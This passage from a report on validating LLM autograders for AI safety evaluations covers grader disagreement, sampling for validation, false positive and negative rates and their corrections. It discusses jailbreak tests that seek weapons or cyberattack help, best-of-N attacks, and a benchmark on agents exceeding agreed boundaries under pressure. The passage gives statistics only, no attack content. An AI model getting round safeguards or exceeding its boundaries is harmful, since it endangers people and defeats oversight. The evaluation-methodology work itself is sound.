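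The low coefficients also need careful interpretation, because if one rater gives nearly everything a 2, the ratings contain little variation for the others to match. This lowers reliability much as low prevalence lowers kappa. On most scales, the raters' average deviation from one another was only about half a point. But it was larger for responses about suicidal thoughts (0.598) than for those about ADHD (0.461), so the psychiatrists differed more where mistakes would be more dangerous.

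### When no single label is right

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) studies responses for which more than one verdict is reasonable, a condition called rating indeterminacy. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two sources of this indeterminacy. A task is ambiguous if it lacks context, such as who is asking and why, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "meaningful help".

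Most evaluators make graders choose one verdict, which loses information. Suppose seven of ten graders mark a response safe and three mark it unsafe. The seven may think "unsafe" is plainly wrong, or they may think either verdict is reasonable and have chosen "safe" only because they had to choose one. Three graders would accept "unsafe" in the first case and all ten would in the second, but the votes are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the difference from the votes unless the task is fully specified.

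One proposal is to ask graders to select every verdict they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks, LLM judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with these fuller ratings. In simulations, forcing graders to choose one verdict also understated how common the property of interest was. A decision based on one grader's verdict differed from the whole grader population's decision for 30% of items.

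If no single label is right, a grader's verdict can be wrong only relative to a stated policy. For example, the evaluator has to decide whether a response counts as unsafe when any qualified grader could reasonably call it unsafe, or only when most would. Developers could then report a range, which in the 1,000-response example runs from 1% unsafe if both graders must agree to 6% if one is enough. The range is more informative than the single figure of 3.5%, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

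Evaluators could also use indeterminacy to excuse a poor rubric. Zhu and colleagues obtained high agreement, which suggests that evaluators should first try to improve the rubric, and treat a response as indeterminate only if informed graders still differ and can explain why.

### Settling disputed responses

Evaluators usually want one label per response, so they need a rule for settling disagreements. A majority vote among three or more graders usually corrects careless mistakes, since two people seldom make the same one. It works badly if only one grader has the expertise to notice a fault. If graders apply different standards, the result depends on whom the evaluator recruited, and the label doesn't show whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

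A senior adjudicator can supply the missing expertise. Zhu and colleagues settled disagreements this way. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* did too, and calculated agreement from the experts' independent labels before a third expert adjudicated. But one person's standard then decides every close case, and an adjudicator who sees only disputed responses cannot correct errors that both graders made.

The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an appendix on the problems of "discrepant resolution", in which researchers re-examine only the cases where a new test and the reference disagree. Revising those labels can improve the new test's apparent accuracy but can't worsen it. An evaluator would make the same mistake by reconsidering human labels only where an autograder disagreed with them.

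Discussion can reveal that graders have read the rubric differently, but the most senior or confident grader may sway the others. It also makes later agreement figures hard to interpret. In *GuardTrace-VL*, three experts discussed ambiguous cases until they reached consensus, and the paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for samples on which all three had initially disagreed. Kappa cannot be positive if all three verdicts differ on every sample, so the figure must describe later verdicts. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by discussing practice examples, revising the rubric, and then measuring agreement on new responses that the graders mark alone.

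Excluding disputed responses is the easiest rule to apply, but it is also the most misleading. In the 1,000-response example, it leaves 950 responses with 100% agreement and a kappa of 1. The unsafe rate falls from 3.5%, by either grader's count, to 1.1% (10 of 950).

Excluding disputed responses can also make an autograder look better. Suppose graders agreed that 10 responses were unsafe, and an adjudicator would have found 25 of the 50 disputed responses unsafe too. If an autograder catches all 10 of the agreed cases but only 10 of the other 25, its sensitivity is 20 out of 35, or 57%. With the disputed responses excluded, it is 10 out of 10. Dropping responses because graders disagreed about them removes the hard cases from the test, unlike dropping a faulty question before testing any model, which is reasonable. A developer that excludes disputed responses should state how many it dropped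 and what the result would be if they all counted as unsafe.

### Should there be a minimum kappa?

McCaslin and colleagues ask reports to state how far human graders agree, but a regulator could go further and reject results below a minimum level of agreement. Conventions for such a minimum already exist. Marzi and colleagues repeat Krippendorff's advice that an alpha of at least 0.80 is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable.

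The argument for requiring a minimum level of agreement is that disclosure alone may change nothing. A developer could publish a kappa of 0.26 in an appendix and still announce in the summary that its model is safe. A minimum would force the developer to improve the rubric or find better graders before making that claim, and would give regulators with little statistical expertise a rule they could enforce.

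The main objection to a minimum agreement score is that developers with safer models would find it harder to meet. The same minimum is much stricter when graders mark few responses unsafe. A minimum of 0.67 allows about 165 disagreements in 1,000 responses when each grader marks half of them unsafe, but only about 22 when each marks 3.5% unsafe.

It would also be easy to game. If a developer added 100 responses so unsafe that both graders flagged all of them to the 1,000 in the example, kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.79, although the graders would still disagree about the same 50 responses. Recruiting like-minded graders or narrowing the rubric could have much the same effect. For example, graders would agree almost perfectly on whether an answer to the kettle question mentions vinegar, but that would not show whether a beginner could follow the answer.

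Supporters can reply that these faults come from a badly designed floor. A regulator could fix the sample in advance, including the share of unsafe and borderline responses, and count only independent verdicts. It could also require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the floor, so that a lucky result on 40 responses would not be enough. These rules would answer most of the objection about prevalence and make padding the sample much harder. Narrow rubrics would remain a problem, as would disagreements like the one between the psychiatrists, where a developer could pass only by choosing a side.

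A single minimum kappa for all safety evaluations is therefore hard to defend. It would be better to require developers with a low kappa on a fixed sample to show the full table, explain why their graders disagreed, and report the result under both the strictest and the most lenient reading of the disputed responses. If the model stays below the danger threshold under both readings, the conclusion can stand despite a low kappa. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the conclusion depends on how the developer settled the disputes, whatever the kappa.

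## Validation of autograders against human labels

Validation checks whether an autograder gives the same verdicts people would. A developer that says it "validated the grader against human labels" may have run a careful study or had one employee look over a few dozen easy answers. Readers need the details of the validation to tell which.

### The steps of a validation study

The evaluator starts by sampling responses, preferably from the evaluation whose score is in question. Answers from an older model or an easier test can make the autograder look more accurate than it is.

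The evaluator recruits labellers who know the subject and keeps them from seeing the autograder's verdicts, each other's verdicts and, if possible, the tested model's name. The labellers practise on responses excluded from the validation, then label the rest alone, using the autograder's rubric. If they disagree, they or a third person settle the label before anyone looks at the autograder's verdict.

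Having two people label each response also gives the evaluator a human baseline against which to compare the autograder's agreement rate. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, six people labelled 90 responses, with two people on each. The LLM judge agreed with individual labellers 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the paired labellers agreed with each other (88.9%).

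The evaluator then makes a table showing how often each combination of human label and autograder verdict occurs. Any estimate based on this table is uncertain because both the evaluation and the labelled sample are finite. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore proposes confidence intervals that account for both sources of uncertainty.

The table should also be broken down by harm category and by tested model, because an autograder can work well on one model's responses and badly on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case with biology questions that had known answers. On a scale where 0 means a judge's verdicts carry no information and 1 means they are perfect, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate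 than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected for the judge's errors but assumed the same error rates for both models, the gap grew to 33 points, still in the wrong direction.

Such breakdowns need large samples. If an evaluator spreads 250 responses evenly over five models and four possible verdicts, each combination of model and verdict has about 12 responses. Even if the autograder makes no errors on those 12, its true error rate for that combination could be around 20%.

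A validation result goes out of date when either the autograder or the tested model changes. Checking a new autograder takes little work, because the evaluator can run it on responses that people have already labelled. Validating the autograder on a new model takes more work, because people have to label that model's responses first.

### Choosing the sample

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the autograder agrees with human labels across the whole evaluation, because every response has the same chance of selection. But it contains few examples of anything rare. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a sample of 200 will contain about four unsafe ones, too few to show whether the autograder catches half of all unsafe responses or nearly all of them.

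To draw a stratified sample, the evaluator divides the responses into groups and takes a chosen number from each. Zhu and colleagues graded 2,400 responses in their biomedical benchmark on four levels, from a refusal to a complete procedure, and only 57 reached the top level. A random sample of 250 would have included about six top-level responses, so the researchers sampled from every level, tested model and subject area.

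*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how wording and language affect safety, stratified its human-labelled sample by language. One person labelled 75 responses in English, 55 in Chinese and 55 that mixed languages, with extra unsafe responses in the sample. This design can reveal whether an autograder works only in English. The overall agreement figure applies to the full evaluation only if the evaluator weights each group by its share of that evaluation.

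A class-balanced sample contains equal numbers of each verdict, usually the autograder's, because the human labels are not known in advance. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labelled 100 responses that the autograder, GPT-4o-mini, had classified as unsafe and 100 that it had classified as safe. Their labels matched the autograder's on 186 of the 200 responses (93%). In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the autograder had classified an unsafe response as safe. The paper concludes that its harmful-response rates are "mild under-estimates".

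That conclusion depends on how many responses the judge flags in the full evaluation. At the sample's error rates, if the judge flags half the responses, as it did in the sample, it reports an unsafe rate of 50% when the true rate is 56%. If it flags 100 responses out of 1,000, 99 of those are unsafe, but so are 13% of the other 900, or 117 responses. The judge then reports 10% when the true rate is 21.6%. The same validation result can therefore mean a small error or a very large one, so a developer that uses a balanced sample should also report how often the autograder returns each verdict in the full evaluation.

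Human labels cannot show how many harmful responses an automated judge missed if they cover only the responses it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attempts to break models' safeguards. An automated judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. This is strong evidence of false alarms, but nobody labelled the responses the judge had passed.

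*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. This probably understates how well they would do in ordinary use, because one judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the subset as harmful.

The opposite mistake is to include only easy cases. The FDA warns of "spectrum bias" in studies that compare very healthy people with very sick ones and leave out everyone in between. Similarly, almost any autograder would do well on a safety evaluation sample that contained only flat refusals and complete instructions, with no partial answers.

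### Separating tuning data from test data

Evaluators often adjust an autograder's prompt until its verdicts match human labels more closely. They then need a separate set of labeled responses to test the adjusted prompt, because some of the improvement comes from fitting the peculiarities of the first set. Suppose an evaluator tries 12 prompts, each of which would agree with human labels on 85% of responses in the long run. If the prompts make unrelated errors, the best of the 12 will typically score about 90% on a sample of 100 responses by luck alone. In practice their errors overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but the best prompt's score is still too high on average.

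The solution is to set some labelled responses aside, choose the autograder's prompt without looking at them, and test the final version on them once. Related responses have to stay in the same set. Zhu and colleagues wrote 480 prompts from 24 scenarios, so splitting the responses at random would put rewordings of the same scenario in both sets.

A RAND report shows how unpredictable tuning can be. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of building an autograder on four sets of responses that experts had already graded:

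- 235 school essays
- 48 written answers to biology questions
- an AI agent benchmark for ordering DNA from a supplier
- 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench

The simplest method gave a language model one rubric and asked for a score. The more complex ones had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into separate criteria or items, or used software to optimise the prompt. The researchers measured each autograder's average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. These are the errors for GPT-4.1, one of the five models they tried:

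| Responses | Single rubric | Split into criteria or items | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA ordering | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |

The single rubric had the lowest error on three of the four sets and nearly matched the best on the fourth. The optimised prompt did worst on three sets. The software had tuned it on synthetic examples. One model wrote these to match a target score, and another model checked them. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts fitted these examples too closely and failed on real ones as a result.

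The pattern was different for the four other models. On harmful requests, optimisation raised their error by no more than 3.3 percentage points, to between 12% and 15%. On essays, it more than doubled the error for three of them. An evaluator therefore can't tell from someone else's results whether tuning an autograder has helped, and has to test the tuned version on real responses with human labels.

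The RAND measure also ignores the direction of errors, which limits its use in safety work. An autograder that scores every response one point too high has the same average error as one that scores every response one point too low. If a developer compares the scores with a danger threshold, the first autograder would overstate the risk and the second would understate it.

### What an overall figure can hide

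An autograder can match people on most responses and still fail on one type. Zhu and colleagues graded responses with fixed rules rather than a language model, but validated the rules as they would an autograder. On the 250 responses that two annotators labelled, the rules matched the settled labels 91.2% of the time, but their macro-F1 was only 0.817.

Macro-F1 is lower because it gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. For each of the four levels, precision is the share of responses placed at that level that belong there, and recall is the share of responses belonging there that the grader finds. F1 combines the two:

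F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four levels. Suppose a grader has an F1 of 0.92 on each of three common levels and 0.51 on a rare one. Its macro-F1 is about 0.82, even though it may grade about 90% of all responses correctly.

Zhu and colleagues attribute their own gap to the less frequent levels, which are hard to tell apart from their neighbours. They do not print results for each level, so a reader cannot tell whether the rules perform worst on the most dangerous one. They do report results for their main measure, whether a response reaches the second-highest level (detailed technical information). The rules found 91.1% of the responses that people placed at that level or above, and 85.4% of the responses that the rules placed there were correct. Some errors came from mistaking harmless quantities for working instructions,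 and others from overlooking useful details that contained no numbers.

A larger failure appears in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, November 2026), which used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to sort more than two million responses into six types. After 30 practice responses, one person labelled 105 of the sorted responses without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 72 responses, or 68.6%.

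| Human label | Responses | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation | 4 | 0 |

"Safe help" means giving limited assistance or a safe alternative when a full answer would be harmful. "Source isolation" means treating quoted or retrieved text as information, not instructions. The rater never used the sixth label, which was for following higher-priority instructions.

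For the first three types, the judge matched the rater on 67 of 74 responses, or 91%. The low overall figure comes mainly from safe help, where the judge labelled 15 of the 22 mismatches as compliance. A judge with this tendency would make a careful model look dangerous in a safeguard test.

Gupta and Tanwisuth had a warning of this problem before any person labelled a response, when they ran the judge under three versions of its prompt. All three verdicts agreed for 80% of the responses finally labelled as compliant but only 48% of those labelled as safe help. A consistency check like this needs no human labels and can help an evaluator choose which verdicts to review, but it can't show which are wrong or whether all three versions share an error.

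The 105 responses also came only from the three most advanced models in the study. No human checked the responses from the other ten models, although these made up most of the total.

### Accuracy and agreement

When an autograder and a human rater disagree, the rater may be wrong. Gupta and Tanwisuth used AI to help re-examine the 33 cases where their autograder and rater disagreed. In 15 of them, the rater chose safe help and the autograder chose compliance. Seven of those 15 responses showed no refusal or limit on the help given, so the rubric did not clearly support the rater's label. The rubric did clearly support it in five others, and the remaining three depended on the user's original request, which neither the rater nor the autograder had seen. None of the four responses that the rater labelled source isolation met the rubric's definition.

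The 68.6% figure therefore measures the judge's agreement with one person, not its accuracy. The researchers left the original labels unchanged after the review, which avoided the bias of correcting labels only where the judge and the person disagreed.

The FDA addressed the same problem for diagnostic tests in nonbinding guidance from 2007. Under the guidance, a manufacturer that compares a new test with a reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition, can report measures of accuracy such as sensitivity and specificity. If it compares the test with some other method, it should report only how often the two agree, using the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The arithmetic is the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but the agreement terms do not imply that the other method is correct.

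Agreement with human labels can understate or overstate an autograder's accuracy. Suppose a labeller is right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts. A perfect autograder would agree with this labeller only 90% of the time. An autograder that is also right on 90%, but makes unrelated errors, would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An autograder that makes exactly the same errors as the labeller would agree on 100%, even though it is right on only 90%.

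Errors in the labels also limit how much improvement an evaluator can detect. Dev and colleagues think their best autograders may already be near this limit, and that incorrect expert grades and ambiguous questions may account for some of the remaining error.

Human labels can sometimes serve as a reference standard. When none exists, the FDA allows a panel of experts to construct one from written criteria, provided that the panel works independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects specimens. In a safety evaluation, this would mean a detailed rubric, qualified labellers who don't see the autograder's verdicts, and a rule for settling disputes. Zhu and colleagues come close to this, so they can reasonably report accuracy, as long as readers understand it as accuracy against that rubric. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one rater, so they call their result agreement rather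 than accuracy.

When qualified people would accept more than one verdict, as in the cases Guerdan and colleagues study, validation can show only that an autograder follows the evaluator's stated policy. That is still useful to a regulator who knows the policy.

### When the work exceeds the labellers' expertise

An expert's rubric does not fully make up for a labeller's lack of expertise. In the RAND study, three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the 48 biology answers using the experts' rubric. Their scores were off by an average of 14% of the scale. GPT-4.1's error was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few graders.

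If RAND had used the assistants' labels as the reference, it would have counted every disagreement with them as an autograder error, even where the autograder was closer to the experts. The same problem arises with expert labels if the autograder is more accurate than the experts. Poor agreement could then mean that the autograder is either worse or better than its labellers, and the FDA states that statistics cannot determine which.

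One approach is to ask labellers an easier question. For each scenario, Zhu and colleagues listed five critical details in advance, and labellers marked whether a response disclosed each one. Recognising a listed detail takes less expertise than judging a whole procedure. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged only whether a model had tried to comply, so they could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run.

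Both approaches make labelling more reliable by narrowing what the labels mean. Zhu and colleagues state that their levels do not show whether the information is correct or would work in practice. This limitation is acceptable in a safeguard test but serious in a capability test.

For some capability tests, the evaluator can check the outcome directly, for example by running the code. For others, the evaluator could take a procedure that specialists know to be sound, plant errors in it and see whether the autograder finds them. The evaluator would then know the right answer without asking anyone to judge a difficult response. But planted errors may be easier to find than the errors a model makes itself, so this would complement expert labels and not replace them.

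For cases where suitable experts are scarce, the FDA's guidance describes a design that needs less of their time. A cheaper method assesses every case, and the reference standard is applied to every case where that method and the new test disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. In a safety evaluation, less specialised labellers would grade the whole validation sample and experts would grade only the smaller set. The evaluator must then adjust for the unequal chance of expert review, because the usual formulas give biased results. The experts also review some cases where the autograder and the other labellers agree, so they can catch mistakes that both share.

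## False positive and false negative rates

A validation study produces two error rates, one for false alarms and one for missed unsafe responses. A regulator who knows only one of them can badly misread a score.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose an autograder grades 100,000 responses in a safeguard test, and 5,000 of them are truly unsafe:

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
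| Grader: unsafe | 4,750 (true positives) | 1,900 (false positives) | 6,650 |
| Grader: safe | 250 (false negatives) | 93,100 (true negatives) | 93,350 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the grader flags, which here is 1,900 out of 95,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe responses that it misses, which is 250 out of 5,000, or 5%. The grader's sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses it flags, is therefore 95%, and its specificity, the share of safe responses it passes, is 98%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen content for safety, defines the false positive and false negative rates this way.

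The choice of column matters because these rates stay the same when the number of unsafe responses changes, as long as the grader treats each kind of response as before. Ratios taken from a row change with that number. In this table, 29% of the flags are false (1,900 of 6,650), and that share would rise if fewer responses were unsafe.

### Why a regulator needs both

A grader can achieve a perfect false negative rate by flagging every response as unsafe, or a perfect false positive rate by flagging none. Many graders produce a numerical score, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off above which a response counts as unsafe. Lowering the cut-off catches more unsafe responses but also flags more safe ones, so a developer free to report only one rate could choose a cut-off that makes that rate low.

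False positives make a model look worse than it is, so the developer may delay a release or add safeguards that hinder harmless users. False negatives hide dangerous behavior and are harder to correct afterwards, because people often review flagged responses and can discard the false positives, but they rarely reread the responses that the grader passed.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a commercial AI agent, outside the safety field, that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations. An automated check passed all 100, so it raised no false alarms but missed all 23 defects.

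The grader's language model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the final check ignored the notes and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A developer's error rates therefore have to describe the verdict that enters the reported score, because rates for the language model alone would not have revealed this fault.

### How the same grader distorts different scores

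The rate a grader reports mixes its correct flags with its false ones:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If the true unsafe rate is 5%, the grader in the table reports a rate of 0.95 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.65%. This overstates the true rate by a third, an error a regulator could probably accept.

If only 0.1% of responses are unsafe, then out of 100,000 responses the grader correctly flags 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. The measured unsafe rate is about 2.1%, some 21 times the true rate, and 95% of the flags are false. A model with no unsafe responses would score 2.0%, so the measured rate barely distinguishes it from a model that fails once in a thousand responses.

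At high rates the bias reverses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of both error rates. For this grader, that is 2 / (2 + 5), or about 29%. If the true rate is 60%, the grader reports 57.8%. The same grader can exaggerate danger in a safeguard test with few failures and understate it in a capability test that the model mostly passes.

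Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging, because tests of attacks on safeguards often count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many responses. Suppose a grader has a 2% false positive rate and sees 100 responses to each request, all of them safe. If its errors are independent, it would flag at least one response for 87% of requests (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the best-of-N (BoN) attack appeared to be the strongest of those compared, but it had the lowest success rate once the researchers allowed for false positives.

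### Correcting the reported rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the equation above to recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the first example, this gives (6.65 − 2) / (95 − 2) = 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers have recently started applying it to LLM judges.

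*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, corrected for the errors of a judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those error rates, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%, because the false positives and false negatives almost cancel out.

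*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within agreed boundaries when under pressure to reach a goal. Software confirms some violations, and a judge that flags too many cases reviews the rest, so *ScopeBench* corrects only the judge's part of the score. If software confirmed violations in 10% of cases and the judge flagged 6.65% of the rest, correcting for our grader's error rates would lower the total from 16.0% to 14.5%. *ScopeBench* reports its uncorrected score as the main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis, to show how much the correction matters.

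The formula assumes that the human labels are right and that the grader has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in the evaluation as in the validation sample. The share of unsafe responses can differ between the two.

### When the correction breaks

The correction is least reliable when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose a grader marks 2.093% of responses as unsafe. If the evaluator believes the grader's false positive rate is 2%, the corrected rate is 0.1%. If the false positive rate is really 1%, the corrected rate is about 1.2%, or twelve times as high. To estimate a 2% false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label around 75,000 safe responses.

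Having people check every response the grader flags takes far less work. In the example, they would read 2,093 responses and find 95 unsafe ones. Dividing 95 by the 95% sensitivity gives the correct total of 100 unsafe responses. The check removes false positives from the count, but the result still depends on knowing the sensitivity.

The formula can also return a negative number. If the grader reports 1.5%, less than its false positive rate, the corrected rate is −0.5%. Evaluators usually replace this with zero, which a reader could mistake for proof that the model is safe. The formula fails in the food-ordering case because the check flags nothing. Its measured sensitivity and false positive rate are both zero, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate from such a check.

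Correction is also less reliable when the grader is weak, because the denominator shrinks as sensitivity approaches the false positive rate, which magnifies every error in the inputs. In the earlier biology example from Fiedler, correction pushed a comparison further in the wrong direction. The judge was weak, and its error rates clearly differed between the tested models.

Fiedler's mathematics example is more worrying because the warning signs were weaker. Gemma 3 was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 8.9 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Yet the judge's measured quality differed so little between the two models that the difference could have been chance. When Fiedler estimated separate error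 rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but was about 26 points wide.

### How uncertain the error rates are

If a grader catches all ten unsafe responses in a test, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that its false negative rate is below about 26%, not that it is 0%. A grader that misses 26% of unsafe responses would still catch all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05.

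If a grader misses none of n unsafe responses, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false negative rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for larger samples. An evaluator needs 59 unsafe responses with no misses to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a random sample needs about 3,000 responses to include 59 unsafe ones.

The uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives this approximation for its variance:

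variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here p is the reported rate over n graded responses, t is the corrected rate, f is the false positive rate measured on m₀ safe responses, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ unsafe ones.

Suppose our grader marks 6.65% of 2,000 responses as unsafe, and people have labelled 200 safe and 100 unsafe responses to measure its errors. The corrected rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 7.3%. An interval that ignored grading errors would run from 5.6% to 7.7% and exclude the true rate. In the paper's simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, intervals that ignored grading errors almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

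Nearly three quarters of the variance in the example comes from the false positive rate and only about 1% from the sensitivity, so under the paper's rule for getting the narrowest interval, people would label about nine safe responses for every unsafe one. I would not want a regulator to adopt that rule unchanged. Only 30 of 300 labels would be for unsafe responses, and even if the grader caught all 30, its miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

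Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate of the unsafe-response rate than human labels combined with an autograder. Suppose both methods use the same number of randomly chosen human labels, and the supply of automated verdicts is unlimited. The corrected estimate for this grader then has about half the variance of the labels-only estimate when 5% of responses are unsafe, but about 23 times the variance when 0.1% are. The two variances are equal at a true rate of about 2.4%.

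### Other ways to report valid intervals

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's rate over all responses by adding the average difference between human and automated verdicts on a labelled sample. If the grader flags 6.65% overall, but flags 66 responses in a sample of 1,000 where people flag 50, the estimate is 6.65% − 1.6% = 5.05%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the automated verdicts less weight when they are uninformative, so a poor grader does less damage to the estimate. Fiedler found it the most dependable of the methods he compared when each model had its own labelled sample. But the sample must resemble the evaluation, including in its share of unsafe responses, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula tolerates a different share.

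Regulators may care more about whether the failure rate is below a limit than about its exact value. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test converts the limit into the rate the grader would report for a model exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. For a limit of 5% and the sample sizes above, the converted limit is 6.65% and the margin is about 1.8 points. The model passes only if the grader flags fewer than about 4.8% of responses, which corresponds to a true failure rate of roughly 3%. The margin is larger when there are few human labels, which gives developers a reason to collect more. Feng and colleagues warn that the test's approximations may be imprecise when the labelled sample is very small or when failures are rare, as severe failures often are.

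*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels support. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

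An evaluator can also show how the result changes across plausible error rates. Diep (2025) did this in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, which tested whether chatbots playing a professional role acknowledge being AI. Diep repeatedly drew pairs of error rates from distributions based on a human-labelled sample and recalculated the results with each pair. Diep applied the same pair to every group of responses, so the analysis could not show whether the judge was less accurate for some roles than for others.

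These methods all address grading errors. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, focuses on other sources of uncertainty, such as the choice of questions and inconsistent answers to the same question. An interval that accounts only for those sources can be narrow and still miss the true value if the grader is biased.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

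*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed error rates for a safety test. The research organisation FAR.AI tested whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, could extract help with weapons or cyberattacks. GPT-5.4-mini scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a jailbreak counted as successful only if the response passed all three cut-offs.

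Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses. They were experts in attacking models, not in the weapons concerned. The final error rates, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

| Domain | False positives | False positive rate | Misses | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 20 of 60 | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 | 7.6% (3.3–16.5) | 8 of 42 | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) |
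| Cyber | 0 of 92 | 0.0% (0.0–4.0) | 5 of 44 | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 | 1.2% (0.2–6.4) | 14 of 52 | 26.9% (16.8–40.3) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 | 2.2% (0.6–7.7) | 11 of 48 | 22.9% (13.3–36.5) |
| Overall | 8 of 354 | 2.3% (1.1–4.4) | 58 of 246 | 23.6% (18.7–29.3) |

The grader agreed with people on 89% of responses, but it missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks and a third of those in biology. The table shows a false positive rate of zero for both biology and cyber, but the biology figure is less certain. It is based on 20 responses and is compatible with a true rate of 16%, while the cyber figure is based on 92 responses.

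False negatives could affect the leaderboard's main measure, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the grader missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. Biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. False negatives cannot fully explain this result, because an expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks against the earlier Grok 4.3.

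Measured against the first set of labels, the grader had a false positive rate of 2.9% and a false negative rate of 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 responses on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They changed 18 labels, deciding that 16 apparent false negatives were not jailbreaks and that two apparent false positives were.

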